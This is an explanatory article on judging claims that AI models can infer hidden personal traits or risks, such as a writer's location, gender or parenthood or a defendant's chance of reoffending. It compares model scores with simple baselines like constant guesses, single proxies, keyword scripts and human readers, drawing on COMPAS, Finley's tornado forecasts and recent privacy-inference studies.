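# Testing claims that AI can infer sensitive traits and risks against simple baselines

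## What it means to say that a model can infer something

American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial program, to help judge the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. The program takes in 137 pieces of information about the defendant. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) came close to matching its accuracy with a formula that used only the defendant's age and number of prior convictions.

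An *inference capability* is the ability to work out a fact about a person or thing that the input does not state. Researchers and journalists credit computer models with many such abilities, such as telling from a photograph whether someone is gay or working out from a few posts where an anonymous writer lives. The evidence is nearly always a test score, which means little until someone has checked whether a simpler method can match it.

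A *baseline* is the simple method, or the group of people, whose score a model must beat before its own score counts as evidence of a capability. Suppose a model names the right city for 85% of the writers in a test. That is impressive if no simpler method gets more than 20%. But if 84% of the writers live in New York, a rule that always answers "New York" gets 84%, and the model has added almost nothing. Such a rule is a *constant guess*, which gives every case the same answer, usually the most common one. For a yes/no trait, its score depends entirely on the *base rate*, the share of cases in the tested population that have the trait or outcome.

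Slightly more sophisticated baselines use a *proxy*, an easily observed feature that can stand in for the hidden fact because the two are correlated. Age is a proxy for the risk of reoffending, because younger defendants reoffend more often. A model that relies on a proxy is still inferring, in the sense just given. But anyone who knows the defendant's age could make much the same inference without the model, which changes what the model's score is evidence for.

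Scoring also needs a *ground truth*, a record of answers that an evaluator treats as correct when marking the guesses. This record can be wrong. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for guesses about eight attributes, including age, income and location. The researchers wrote the answer key without asking the users, by reading the same profiles with some help from forum names and search engines. When they labelled about a quarter of the data a second time, the two readers agreed on 222 of the 246 attributes about which both felt fairly sure. A model's score therefore measures how often it agrees with a careful human reader, which is probably close to how often it is right about the user.

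### Inferring, reading, looking up and remembering

A model can give a correct answer without inferring anything. In one example from Staab and colleagues, a PhD student mentions the master's degree "in my pocket", and the correct answer for education is a master's degree, so the model only has to read it from the text. In another, a user complains about an intersection where they always get stuck waiting for a "hook turn". The comment names no city, but GPT-4 inferred Melbourne using the phrase as a proxy, because drivers make that manoeuvre particularly there.

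The researchers graded each of their 1,184 labels from 1 to 5 by how hard a person found it. The student's comment is an example of level 1, which has 311 labels, so perhaps a quarter of the dataset tests little more than reading comprehension.

Looking a fact up is harder to separate from inference. At level 4, human labellers often needed a search engine but had less reasoning to do than at level 3. For example, a comment might mention a drink sold in only one region. GPT-4 did better at level 4 (84%) than at level 3 (78%), as one would expect of a system with a large store of facts. Even the hook turn example requires a fact that a search engine supplies in seconds. It is therefore sensible to compare the model with a person who has a search engine.

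A model may also be recalling the test item, or the person, from its training data. Security researchers treat this as a separate problem. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) sets out the usual division: attribute inference targets sensitive properties that nobody has explicitly disclosed, membership inference tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data, and data extraction recovers memorized content directly.

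Staab and colleagues tested whether models had memorized the 720 longer comments in their dataset. They gave models the beginning of each comment and compared the continuation with the 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that followed in the original. The close matches were two well-known jokes, thirteen web addresses and a few other stock passages. Word-for-word recall is therefore unlikely to explain the results for the models they could test, which did not include Anthropic's. The test does not show whether a model had learned something about a user from other pages, though this seems a smaller worry for pseudonymous accounts.

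### One thousand people, fifty with the trait

Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 have some trait, a base rate of 5%. A model evaluates all 1,000 and predicts that 130 have the trait.

| | Has the trait | Does not have it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model answers "yes" | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Model answers "no" | 10 | 860 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all answers that are right. The model gets 40 plus 860 out of 1,000 right, or 90%. Always guessing "no" gets 950 right, or 95%, so the model is less accurate than a method that uses no information about anyone.

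The other common measures distinguish between types of error. *Precision* is the share of "yes" answers that are right, here 40 of 130, or 31%. *Recall*, also called the *true positive rate*, is the share of people with the trait whom the model finds, 40 of 50, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the trait whom the model wrongly flags, 90 of 950, or about 9.5%. The constant guess never answers "yes", so its recall and false positive rate are both zero and its precision is undefined.

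The model may still be useful, or dangerous, to someone who wants to find the 50 people with the trait. Of the 130 people the model lists, 40 have it, whereas a random selection of 130 would include six or seven.

Most models produce a number for each person, and the evaluator chooses a cut-off above which the number counts as "yes". Moving the cut-off changes every figure above. *AUC* ("area under the curve") avoids this choice by measuring only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the trait ranks above a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 50%. The table allows 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. If we use only the model's yes-or-no answers, the person with the trait ranks higher in 40 × 860 = 34,400 pairs and ties in 12,200, so the AUC is (34,400 + 6,100) / 47,500, or 85%. The constant guess ties in every pair and gets 50%. The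 model is therefore 5 points behind the constant guess on accuracy but 35 points ahead on AUC.

AUC does not account for the base rate. If the same model, with the same recall and false positive rate, is used on a population where one person in 200 has the trait, its AUC stays at 85% but its precision falls to about 4%. This means that about 96 of every 100 people it flags do not have the trait.

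*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how, in 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of 2,803 experimental forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", of which 96.6% were right. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley's forecasts were still useful. Tornadoes occurred in 28 of the 100 cases for which he forecast one, compared with under 2% of all cases, and those 28 were more than half of the 51 that observers recorded. That same year, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a score that amounts to recall minus the false positive rate. Finley's forecasts score 0.52 on this measure, while a constant guess scores zero.

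The ground truth was also unreliable. Finley thought his roughly 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the territory, so some of his 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

Summary figures for rare events are easy to misread. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, from an Australian weather research body, interprets an odds ratio of 45 as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit and not a false alarm. That cannot be right, because there were 28 hits and 72 false alarms. The odds ratio is the odds of a tornado after a "tornado" forecast divided by the odds after a "no tornado" forecast. Readers can avoid this mistake by asking for the four counts behind a single number (hits, false alarms, misses and correct "no tornado" forecasts).

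### Where the habit comes from

The practice of comparing expert judgement with a simple formula owes most to the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared the two as ways of forecasting human behaviour. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that about 20 studies were available in 1954 and that the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every one. In Grove and Meehl's own later count of 136 studies, the formula did better in 64, roughly tied in 64 and did worse in 8, even though the clinicians usually had more information. In one of the early studies, college counsellors with interviews, personality tests and an eight-page personal record predicted freshman grades no better than an equation that used only an aptitude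 test score and high school grades.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that this result is true almost by definition, given how Meehl set up the contest. The question has a few possible answers, the data are machine-readable, and scores are averaged over all cases. Suppose that, among people with identical data, a share *q* turn out to have the outcome. If the penalty for a forecast is its squared error, the best forecast for each of these people is *q*, and a table of past rates directly estimates *q*. This requires the future to resemble the past, and Recht notes that such rules quickly become outdated.

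Average accuracy can also obscure correct predictions about rare cases. Meehl's own example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. A clinician who notices the leg gets that Friday right, but this hardly changes the clinician's average. Similarly, in a privacy test, a model that spots a rare and revealing detail about a handful of people will barely outscore a formula overall, even though it exposes those people.

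Most of Meehl's formulas used weights fitted to data. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that fitting the weights was often unnecessary. Weighting three standardized measures of graduate applicants equally (test score, grades and the selectivity of their college) gave a correlation of .48 with later faculty ratings, compared with .19 for the admissions committee, although the committee's figure comes from only 23 students. Dawes attributed this to people being good at choosing which facts to consider but bad at combining them.

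Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, made the same comparison in machine learning. Rules that used a single attribute came within about 3 percentage points of the accuracy of C4, a leading program for building decision trees, on most of 16 standard datasets.

### Errors in both directions

One of Holte's datasets tests an inference about people, namely the party of each of 435 members of the US Congress, given their votes on 16 questions. C4 got 95.6% right, while always guessing the same party got 61.4%. An evaluator who stopped there would report a gap of 34 points and might conclude that C4 was worryingly good at detecting political allegiance. But a rule based on a single vote got 95.2%, only 0.4 points less than C4. The choice of proxy also matters. With the most telling vote removed, the best one-vote rule got only 86.8%, so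 an evaluator who overlooked that vote would have wrongly credited C4 with an advantage of almost 9 points.

The opposite mistake is to set the baseline too high, which hides a real ability. On a set of 57 labour contracts, C4 scored 77.2% and the single-attribute rule 71.5%, though with so few cases the difference may be due to chance, which confidence intervals can help assess. Holte also calculated how well the best single rule would do if it were picked after seeing the test answers, and got 87.4%. This is a sound way to find an upper limit, which was his purpose, but anyone who took the figure for an ordinary baseline would conclude that C4 had learned less than a one-line rule.

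A tie on one dataset also doesn't imply a tie on another. On a dataset of chess endgames, the single-attribute rule got 67.6% and C4 got 99.2%, because no single feature of the position is enough to predict the answer reliably. Comparisons with human baselines vary in the same way. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that people and algorithms performed about equally under one set of conditions, but that algorithms did better on three other datasets.

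A model can also score badly because of how the evaluator questions it. Most of the models that Staab and colleagues tested often failed to give their guesses in the requested format. The team had GPT-4 reformat the answers and read the remaining ones by hand. If they had used a script that marked every malformed answer wrong, the models would have scored much lower. Google's models also declined 10.7% of the prompts, but a refusal shows how a model responds to one way of asking, and someone else may word the request differently. A low score from one careless prompt is therefore only a lower bound on the model's ability.

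## Choosing and building the simple comparison

The baseline a score has to beat depends on the claim being tested. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed the messages in which people stated their own age, gender or background, then had Llama 3.3, a freely downloadable language model, infer each person's gender, age bracket and country from the rest. For gender, it scored a weighted F1 of 0.76 out of a possible 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one answer, and weighted F1 averages it over all answers in proportion to how many people each answer is correct for.

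People could cite that 0.76 in support of at least four claims, and they often slide from one to another.

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
| --- | --- |
| The data contain the information | Any method at all, against the constant guess |
| The model extracts it better than a cheap rule | The model, against the best simple method that someone can build |
| The model adds to what a given actor could already do | The model, against that actor's best existing option |
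| The model does it more cheaply or at larger scale | The cost per person at equal accuracy |

If any model, however simple, reliably beats the constant guess on new cases, the data contain the information. A model's failure is much weaker evidence that the information is missing, since a better one might still find it. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) tests whether a person's gender, or German or Turkish background, can be inferred from German résumés written by language models. It deliberately uses word counts and a simple regression because these show which words carry the information.

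Anyone who claims that an actor could already do something has to say who the actor is. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024) proposed judging open models by their *marginal risk*, the risk they add relative to existing technologies. They concluded that research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, was not good enough to estimate marginal risk. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, also subtracts the risk posed by models that companies have already released. One company's safety policy sets its threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the policy does not define how much uplift is material.

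Evaluators should record the time and money each method takes as well as its accuracy, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model helps an actor. A model may beat every simple formula and still add nothing for a stalker who can spend an afternoon using a search engine. It may also lose to a classifier trained on thousands of labelled profiles, yet help a stalker who has no such profiles.

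A baseline that does not fit the claim can make an effect appear where there is none. *Compared to What?* (2026) tests whether language models change their medical advice when someone rewrites a patient's message, such as by using colourful or uncertain language. Models sometimes change their answers after any rewording, so a claim that tone matters needs ordinary paraphrases as its baseline. Against paraphrases, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant, all involving colourful language and the smaller of two models. The results were very different against a simpler baseline that used a fixed sentence.

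### Eight baselines, roughly from weakest to strongest

The *constant guess* gives the same answer for everyone, chosen using the training data. For accuracy, the best constant is the most common answer, and for squared error it is the average. If the measure is F1 and 40% of people have the trait, always answering "no" scores 0 and always answering "yes" scores 0.57, so the model should be compared with "yes". If a model cannot beat the constant, its score is no evidence that its input is informative.

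Researchers still leave out the constant guess, a baseline that predicts the same answer for everyone. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) re-ran published models that group similar people to predict whether someone would prefer a room warmer or cooler. The original study did not include a constant guess. When the replicators added one, it scored higher than all the group-based models on one dataset and about the same on the other.

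For the *best single feature* baseline, the evaluator finds the most accurate one-feature rule for each feature in the training data and keeps the best one. If there are hundreds of candidates, one will look good by luck, so it is safer to choose among them on a part of the training data not used to fit the rules. This baseline tests whether the model predicts better than one strong proxy would alone.

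A *regression on two to five features* tests whether a few obvious facts, added together, can make the prediction. Someone who knows the subject should choose the features, and a few hundred labelled cases are usually enough to fit the weights. With fewer cases, the equal weights Dawes recommended are a sensible substitute.

A baseline with only one feature can make a complex model look better than it is. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) compares complex models with a one-feature baseline across hundreds of life outcomes and finds very little improvement for the median outcome. A few outcomes seemed to be exceptions. For one of these, the researchers added the child's height percentile at age 9 to the baseline, and the two-feature model nearly matched the complex one.

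A *keyword or lookup script* searches the text for phrases that state or nearly state the answer, or for entries in a list, such as place names. It needs no labelled data, and it tests whether the model is mostly reading the answer from the text. Zaman and Garimella report no such script, but we can estimate how one would do for country. If every Brazilian in the study wrote in Portuguese and nobody else did, a rule that answers "Brazil" for Portuguese and "India" for everything else would score about 0.49. The constant guess scored 0.26 and the researchers' trained classifier 0.52, so that classifier may have learned little beyond recognizing Portuguese. Llama scored 0.86, which is too high for language detection alone to explain.

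A *standard classifier on the full input* uses the same input as the model but lacks a language model's background knowledge. For text, the usual method is TF-IDF, which turns each document into a list of word weights. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the document by (log(*N*/*d*) + 1), where *N* is the number of documents and *d* is the number that contain the word, so words found in fewer documents count for more. A logistic regression or similar linear method then learns to predict the answer from these weights. For tables of numbers, the usual choice is XGBoost or another program that combines many small decision trees.

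Such classifiers can be very strong. *CHiPS* (2026), a study of who wrote which Romanian texts, includes a linear classifier that uses sequences of two to five characters. It named the right author for all 58 held-out groups of texts, while guessing the same author every time was right for nine. The texts therefore contain the information needed to identify their authors, but because the linear classifier's score was perfect, this test can't be used to show that another model extracts more.

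Zaman and Garimella trained XGBoost on word and phrase weights and on measures of style, topic and sentiment. It scored 0.48 for age, close to Llama's 0.51, but only 0.64 for gender. Llama's background knowledge seems to have helped much more with gender than with age.

Giving the same prompt to an *older or smaller model* tests whether the ability is new. In a trial on 100 people, Zaman and Garimella found that a version of Llama with about a ninth as many parameters got the country right 68% of the time, against 83% for the large one. A model that runs on a home computer therefore already had much of that ability. For gender, the small model was right 62% of the time and the large one 76%. Always answering "male" would have been right for 66% of the full group, so the small model showed no sign of being able to infer gender. With only 100 people, differences of a few points could easily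 be due to chance.

Comparing the model with *untrained people* tests whether it detects anything an ordinary reader would miss. They should see the same material and answer the same question as the model. *People with a search engine* are the most demanding baseline for most privacy claims, and the closest to what a curious or malicious person would do. They need as much time as that person would plausibly spend, because a two-minute limit makes them effectively the same baseline as untrained people without a search engine.

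The order is approximate because a good keyword list can beat a regression, and a classifier can beat untrained people. It is therefore worth building several baselines and comparing the AI with the best-performing one that is relevant to the claim.

### Fields that relied on weak baselines

Recommender systems predict what a user will want to buy or watch. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) re-examined neural methods from prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018. They managed to reproduce 12, and simple methods, such as recommending whatever similar users liked, could outperform 11 of those.

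A more recent case comes from biology, where researchers can switch genes off or turn them up in living cells and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Several groups built deep learning models, some pretrained on data from millions of cells, to predict these changes without running the experiment. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven of these models against deliberately crude rules.

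In one test, the models had to predict what happens when researchers increase the activity of two genes at once. The training data contained 100 experiments on single genes and half of the 124 experiments on pairs. The baseline added the separate effects of the two genes and ignored the experiments on pairs. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than the baseline. In another test, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that was absent from the training experiments. The baseline always predicted the average result over all the training experiments, and no deep model consistently beat it.

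The papers that introduced the models reported progress because they compared them with methods that were easy to beat. One was a model not designed for unseen genes. Another was a linear model that, as the researchers set it up, appears to have predicted no change for any unseen gene. The most accurate method in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' own test of unseen genes was also linear, but they had first fitted part of it to data from the same kind of experiment in a different cell line, and this more relevant data improved predictions when using a more complex model had not.

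The dispute has since moved to which measures to use. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* compares 13 measures on 14 datasets and argues that several common ones barely distinguish good predictions from uninformative ones. On the measures that do, deep models beat the average, the no-change rule and the linear model. In *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) found a correlation above 0.95 between predicted and actual gene activity on most of their datasets, with the highest agreement where the experiment had barely changed the cells. Predicting "no change" does well in such cases, for the same reason that predicting "no tornado" did well against Finley.

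Measuring the change itself avoids this problem, but it has not shown that deep learning is better. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a trivial linear method still outperforms every deep variant on one dataset when scored on predicted changes. A recent review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out". Whether or not the deep models eventually prove better, the early claims of progress rested on inadequate baselines.

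These could be unlucky fields. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, therefore looked more widely, at 36 prediction tasks from deep learning studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. They had a language model, Claude Opus 5, write a baseline for each task, with no pretrained components, no graphics processors and 30 minutes of running time. They then calculated how much of the published model's advantage over a trivial predictor, such as a constant guess, the baseline recovered:

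strength = (baseline score − trivial score) / (published model's score − trivial score)

A strength of 0 means the baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, and 1 means it matches the published model. The median strength was 0.955, and the baseline equalled or beat the deep learning method on 12 of the 36 tasks. Strength was below 0.5 on six tasks, all of which had raw sequences, chemical structures or atomic coordinates as inputs instead of tables of features, though the baselines did well on some other tasks of that kind.

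Some of these baselines may not count as simple, since 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The language model also often had access to the published score it was meant to match. Still, the study shows that lack of time, the usual excuse for leaving out a baseline, is no longer a good one.

Applying the same formula to Zaman and Garimella's results shows that XGBoost recovers 89% of Llama's advantage over the constant guess for age, 50% for gender and 43% for country. A headline about "inferring demographics" would group age, where a standard classifier does nearly as well as Llama, with gender and country, where the gap is larger.

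### Keeping the comparison fair

Every method must be tested on the same question and the same cases, because leaving out hard cases raises a method's average. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested some methods that could not handle every gene, so for unseen genes they scored only the experiments that all the methods could predict. The alternative is to count a missing answer as wrong. In Ellington and colleagues' study, 23 of 180 attempts produced no usable predictions, and counting them as zero lowers the mean strength from 0.857 to 0.796.

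Two models can be tested on the same cases but given different sets of possible answers. Llama could name any country, and 124 of its 1,057 answers were countries outside the study, mostly the United States. XGBoost chose among only four countries. This made Llama's task harder, so its real advantage in identifying country is probably larger than the scores suggest.

All methods also need to be tested on the same held-out data, which nobody has used to build any of them. If test data leaks into the building of one method, that method gains an unfair advantage. With language models, this is usually the model under test, because its training data may include the test posts. A baseline can also benefit from a leak, for example if its builder computes the TF-IDF weights on all the documents before setting the test documents aside. *CHiPS* computed these weights on training texts only. It also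 kept all the passages from one source text on the same side of the split, since a classifier could otherwise recognize the source instead of the author.

A leak of test data is tolerable if it works against the conclusion. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues could get predictions from two of the deep models only by giving them some of the true test values. This could only help those models, but they still failed to beat the baselines.

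All the methods must also be scored against the same ground truth, with the same measure. Comparing a new score with one from an older paper is risky, because the older paper may have used another version of the dataset or divided the texts differently. Another problem arises when people create the ground truth by reading the profiles, as Staab and colleagues did. Human participants who read the profiles in the same way will tend to agree with the labellers, even when both are wrong about the writer. This favours people, and perhaps language models, over a formula that uses other clues.

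Unequal tuning is probably the most common fault, and it usually favours the new model. Developers spend months on their model and then run the baseline once with default settings. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve a class of physics equations faster than standard numerical methods. Of these, 60 understated how well the standard methods perform. *Can AI be Easy?* (2026) lists several results in software engineering where a complex method's advantage shrank once someone tuned the simple one carefully.

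Occasionally, researchers put too little work into the complex method rather than the simple one. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering a language model towards a topic such as baseball, simple methods beat sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that researchers can turn up or down. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, noticed that the AxBench team had used the same steering strength for every feature. They tried 20 strengths for each feature and used labelled data to choose better features. The autoencoders then came close to a standard fine-tuning method, although asking the model to mention the topic still worked better.

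Trying out prompts is a way of tuning a language model. An evaluator who tests ten prompts and keeps the best should also give the baseline ten attempts, and should choose the best of each using data outside the test set.

Choosing features after seeing the test results sets the baseline too high, as with the rule Holte picked in hindsight. In a subtler case, the researchers in the survey study added the height percentile after they knew where the elaborate model had done well. Height plausibly explains that success, but this does not show that anyone would have thought to use it in advance.

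Finally, the baseline should not use labelled data that the imagined actor would lack. Ellington and colleagues measured how much labels matter on nine tasks. The median strength was 0.82 to 0.88 with all the training data, 0.80 with half the rows, 0.62 with a tenth and 0.17 with none, though with only nine tasks, only the last drop was statistically significant. In each round of testing, Zaman and Garimella trained XGBoost on the survey answers of about 845 people but gave Llama none. This is a demanding test of whether Llama extracts more than a simple method, and Llama passed it for gender and country. The test has little relevance to a stalker, who has no survey, though an advertising company might well have one.

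### A worked example: is the writer a parent?

In this invented example, a company announces that its language model can tell from a person's forum posts whether they are a parent, with 88% accuracy. An evaluator has 1,000 forum profiles whose writers have said in a survey whether they have children, and 400 of them do.

The evaluator first chooses an actor, such as a fraudster who wants to send parents fake messages about their children. The fraudster has a search engine and last year's free language model, but no labelled profiles. The evaluator then randomly divides the profiles into a building half and a test half, each with 200 parents, and sets the test half aside. Every method, including the new model's prompt, gets one day of tuning on the building half.

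The constant guess is "not a parent". The best single feature is whether the person has ever posted in the forum's education section. The regression adds the age of the account, the share of posts before 8 a.m. and the number of posts about housing. The keyword script searches for phrases such as "my son" and "my kids". The classifier is a logistic regression on TF-IDF weights. The older model gets the same prompt as the new one. Two groups of volunteers read the test profiles, one with a search engine.

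The keyword script flags 110 of the 500 test profiles. Of these, 100 belong to parents, and some of the other ten belong to teachers who write "my kids". A model can mostly classify the flagged profiles by reading what they say, without having to infer much. The evaluator therefore also scores every method on the other 390 profiles, which include 100 from parents who use none of the script's phrases.

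| Method | Correct, all 500 | Correct, 390 without a key phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant guess | 300 (60%) | 290 (74%) |
| Best single feature | 345 (69%) | 288 (74%) |
| Regression on four features | 365 (73%) | 295 (76%) |
| Keyword script | 390 (78%) | 290 (74%) |
| Standard classifier | 400 (80%) | 298 (76%) |
| Older language model | 430 (86%) | 325 (83%) |
| Untrained people | 410 (82%) | 304 (78%) |
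| People with a search engine | 435 (87%) | 329 (84%) |
| New language model | 440 (88%) | 334 (86%) |

The company's announcement leads readers to compare 88% with 60%, a gap of 28 points. The keyword script, which infers nothing, accounts for 18 of those points. On the 390 profiles that require inference, the new model gets 44 more right than the constant guess, a lead of about 11 points.

That shows that the profiles contain the information even when the writer does not state it. The classifier alone would not have shown this, because it beat the constant guess by only eight profiles, which could easily be luck.

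The claim that the model extracts the information better than a simple rule also holds. The best simple rule on these profiles is the classifier, which got 298 right, 36 fewer than the model. If the classifier had got 330 right, the claim would have failed. A mistake by the evaluator could also have made the claim seem to fail. Suppose the evaluator had read the test half and added "school run" and "half-term" to the keyword list because parents there happened to use them. The script's score would have risen, and the model's lead over it would have looked smaller than it is.

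The results do not support the claim that the new model helps the fraudster. It gets 334 of the 390 profiles right, compared with 325 for last year's model and 329 for people with a search engine, and these differences are too small to show that it adds anything. The classifier is not a relevant comparison here because the fraudster has no labelled profiles to train it on. The conclusion would change for a fraudster who had neither alternative and could only skim the posts, because the untrained readers got only 304 right.

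The evaluator cannot tell from accuracy whether the model makes the fraud cheaper. If the volunteers with a search engine took six minutes per profile, they spent 50 hours on the 500 profiles. The evaluator would need the corresponding times for both language models, and the older one may be as fast as the new one.

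## Reoffending and other life outcomes

Researchers have built formulas for predicting reoffending since the 1920s, and American courts and prisons now use them in decisions about bail, sentences and parole. COMPAS is among the best known. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, staff ask defendants its 137 questions after arrest, including whether their parents ever went to prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The program turns the answers into a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high.

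Dressel and Farid compared COMPAS with untrained people as well as with the two-variable formula. Their critics objected mostly to the human comparison, and later experiments found that people's scores can vary greatly depending on how the experiment is set up.

### The experiment in Broward County

The data cover 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and include their COMPAS scores and whether the police arrested them again within two years. Dressel and Farid picked 1,000 of these defendants at random and wrote a short description of each, giving the person's age and sex, the current charge and its seriousness, and the number of earlier adult and juvenile offences.

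They then recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which reuses the data, reports that 400 workers judged 50 defendants each, which gave 20 judgements per defendant. Workers predicted, yes or no, whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. After each answer, they learned whether it was right and how accurate they had been so far. Each worker earned $1, plus a $5 bonus for getting more than 65% right.

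The COMPAS figures for the 1,000 defendants come from Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), and those for the full dataset come from Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

| Method | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Always answering "no" | 52% |
| Average worker | 62.1% (median 64.0%) |
| Majority vote of 20 workers | 67.0% |
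| COMPAS, same 1,000 defendants | 65.2% |
| COMPAS, all 7,214 defendants | 65.4% |
| Regression on seven facts | 66.6% |
| Regression on age and prior convictions | Almost identical to COMPAS |

A second group of workers also saw each defendant's race. Their majority vote was right 66.5% of the time, so knowing race made almost no difference to accuracy.

The average worker did slightly worse than COMPAS, and the majority vote did slightly better. The vote's lead over COMPAS is small enough to be chance, but *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues) points out that the average worker's deficit was statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a crowd of strangers with seven facts can match the program. It does not quite support the popular claim, in a headline cited by *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*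 (Bansak, 2018), that "random people get the same results" as the courts' algorithms.

Individual workers' scores ranged from 38% to 80%, which Bansak takes as a warning against relying on any one person. Luck probably explains most of that range. If 400 people each had a 62% chance of getting any question right, and each answered 50 questions, we would expect the worst to score about 42% and the best about 82%. If an evaluator picked out the top scorers as skilled forecasters, their scores would probably fall towards the average on the next 50 cases.

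Pooling the workers' predictions helped, but much less than it would have if their mistakes had been independent. In that case, the majority vote of 20 people who each have a 62% chance of being right would be right about 86% of the time. The actual figure was 67%, because workers who read the same few facts tend to be wrong about the same defendants. For example, nearly all of them will be wrong about a 19-year-old with five earlier offences who never offends again.

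Two methods can also be equally accurate but give different answers. The workers' majority vote and COMPAS agreed on 692 of the 1,000 defendants, so for nearly a third of them the prediction depended on which method someone used. The vote was correct for 670 defendants and COMPAS for 652, so both must have been correct for 507 and both wrong for 185. Only the vote was correct for 163, and only COMPAS for 145.

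Statistical models with the same overall accuracy also often disagree about particular people, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes in its study of RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. When a model and its baseline are equally accurate, counting how often they disagree is therefore useful. Frequent disagreement may mean that each captures information the other misses, and that a combination could be more accurate than either.

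### Why two facts were enough

The tie is less strange than the number 137 makes it look. Holsinger and colleagues note that COMPAS collects many facts about a person's changing circumstances, but that relatively few of them contribute to the overall risk score. Equivant, COMPAS's owner, publishes little about how the score works. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that attempts to reconstruct it point to something close to a linear regression. If so, Dressel and Farid compared one simple formula with another, and their result is little evidence of what more complex models could do. The review describes the evidence on that question as mixed.

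Age seems to matter a great deal in any formula for predicting reoffending. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tests whether COMPAS scores predict a defendant's age group better than they predict reoffending, which would suggest that they measure the wrong thing. The researchers could not rule this out for COMPAS or for their own regression, which they trained on sex, age, criminal record and current charge.

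The facts available about defendants also limit how accurate any method can be. Suppose 100 defendants have identical descriptions and 60 of them will reoffend. A method that uses only the description has to make the same prediction for all 100, so it can get at most 60 right. If most descriptions are like this, a careful reader, a regression and a large neural network will all score about the same. The majority vote, COMPAS and both regressions scored between about 65% and 67%, as we would expect if they were all close to such a limit.

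A formula that reaches the limit of accuracy in one place may not do so elsewhere. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) cites research on defendants in Florida and Kentucky in which models small enough to fit on one page beat COMPAS and matched the accuracy of opaque models. The research also found that models of reoffending transfer poorly between jurisdictions and need local retraining. A published formula may therefore be too weak a baseline, and evaluators should refit it on local cases.

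The data are also an imperfect measure of reoffending, because they record arrests and many crimes never lead to one. In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, the computational social scientist Sharad Goel says that rearrest for low-level crime depends on where the police are active, which is mostly in minority neighbourhoods. Some of the accuracy of every method in the table may therefore come from predicting police activity. Return to prison is no better a measure, because people can go back without committing a new crime. These errors affect the workers, the formulas and COMPAS alike, so comparing them still shows which best predicts arrest.

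### Did the experiment train its participants?

Several members of Holsinger's team had spent much of their careers developing or studying risk assessment tools, though none had ties to COMPAS. They argued that Dressel and Farid had given the workers an unfair advantage over a real judge. The descriptions contained almost only strong predictors of reoffending, whereas a judge has to find those predictors in a large amount of information about family, health, housing and the victim. Workers also learned after every answer whether they were right, which judges rarely do. The bonus gave workers a reason to look up the best predictors online, and a task advertised as "Predicting Crime" may have attracted people who already knew something about the subject.

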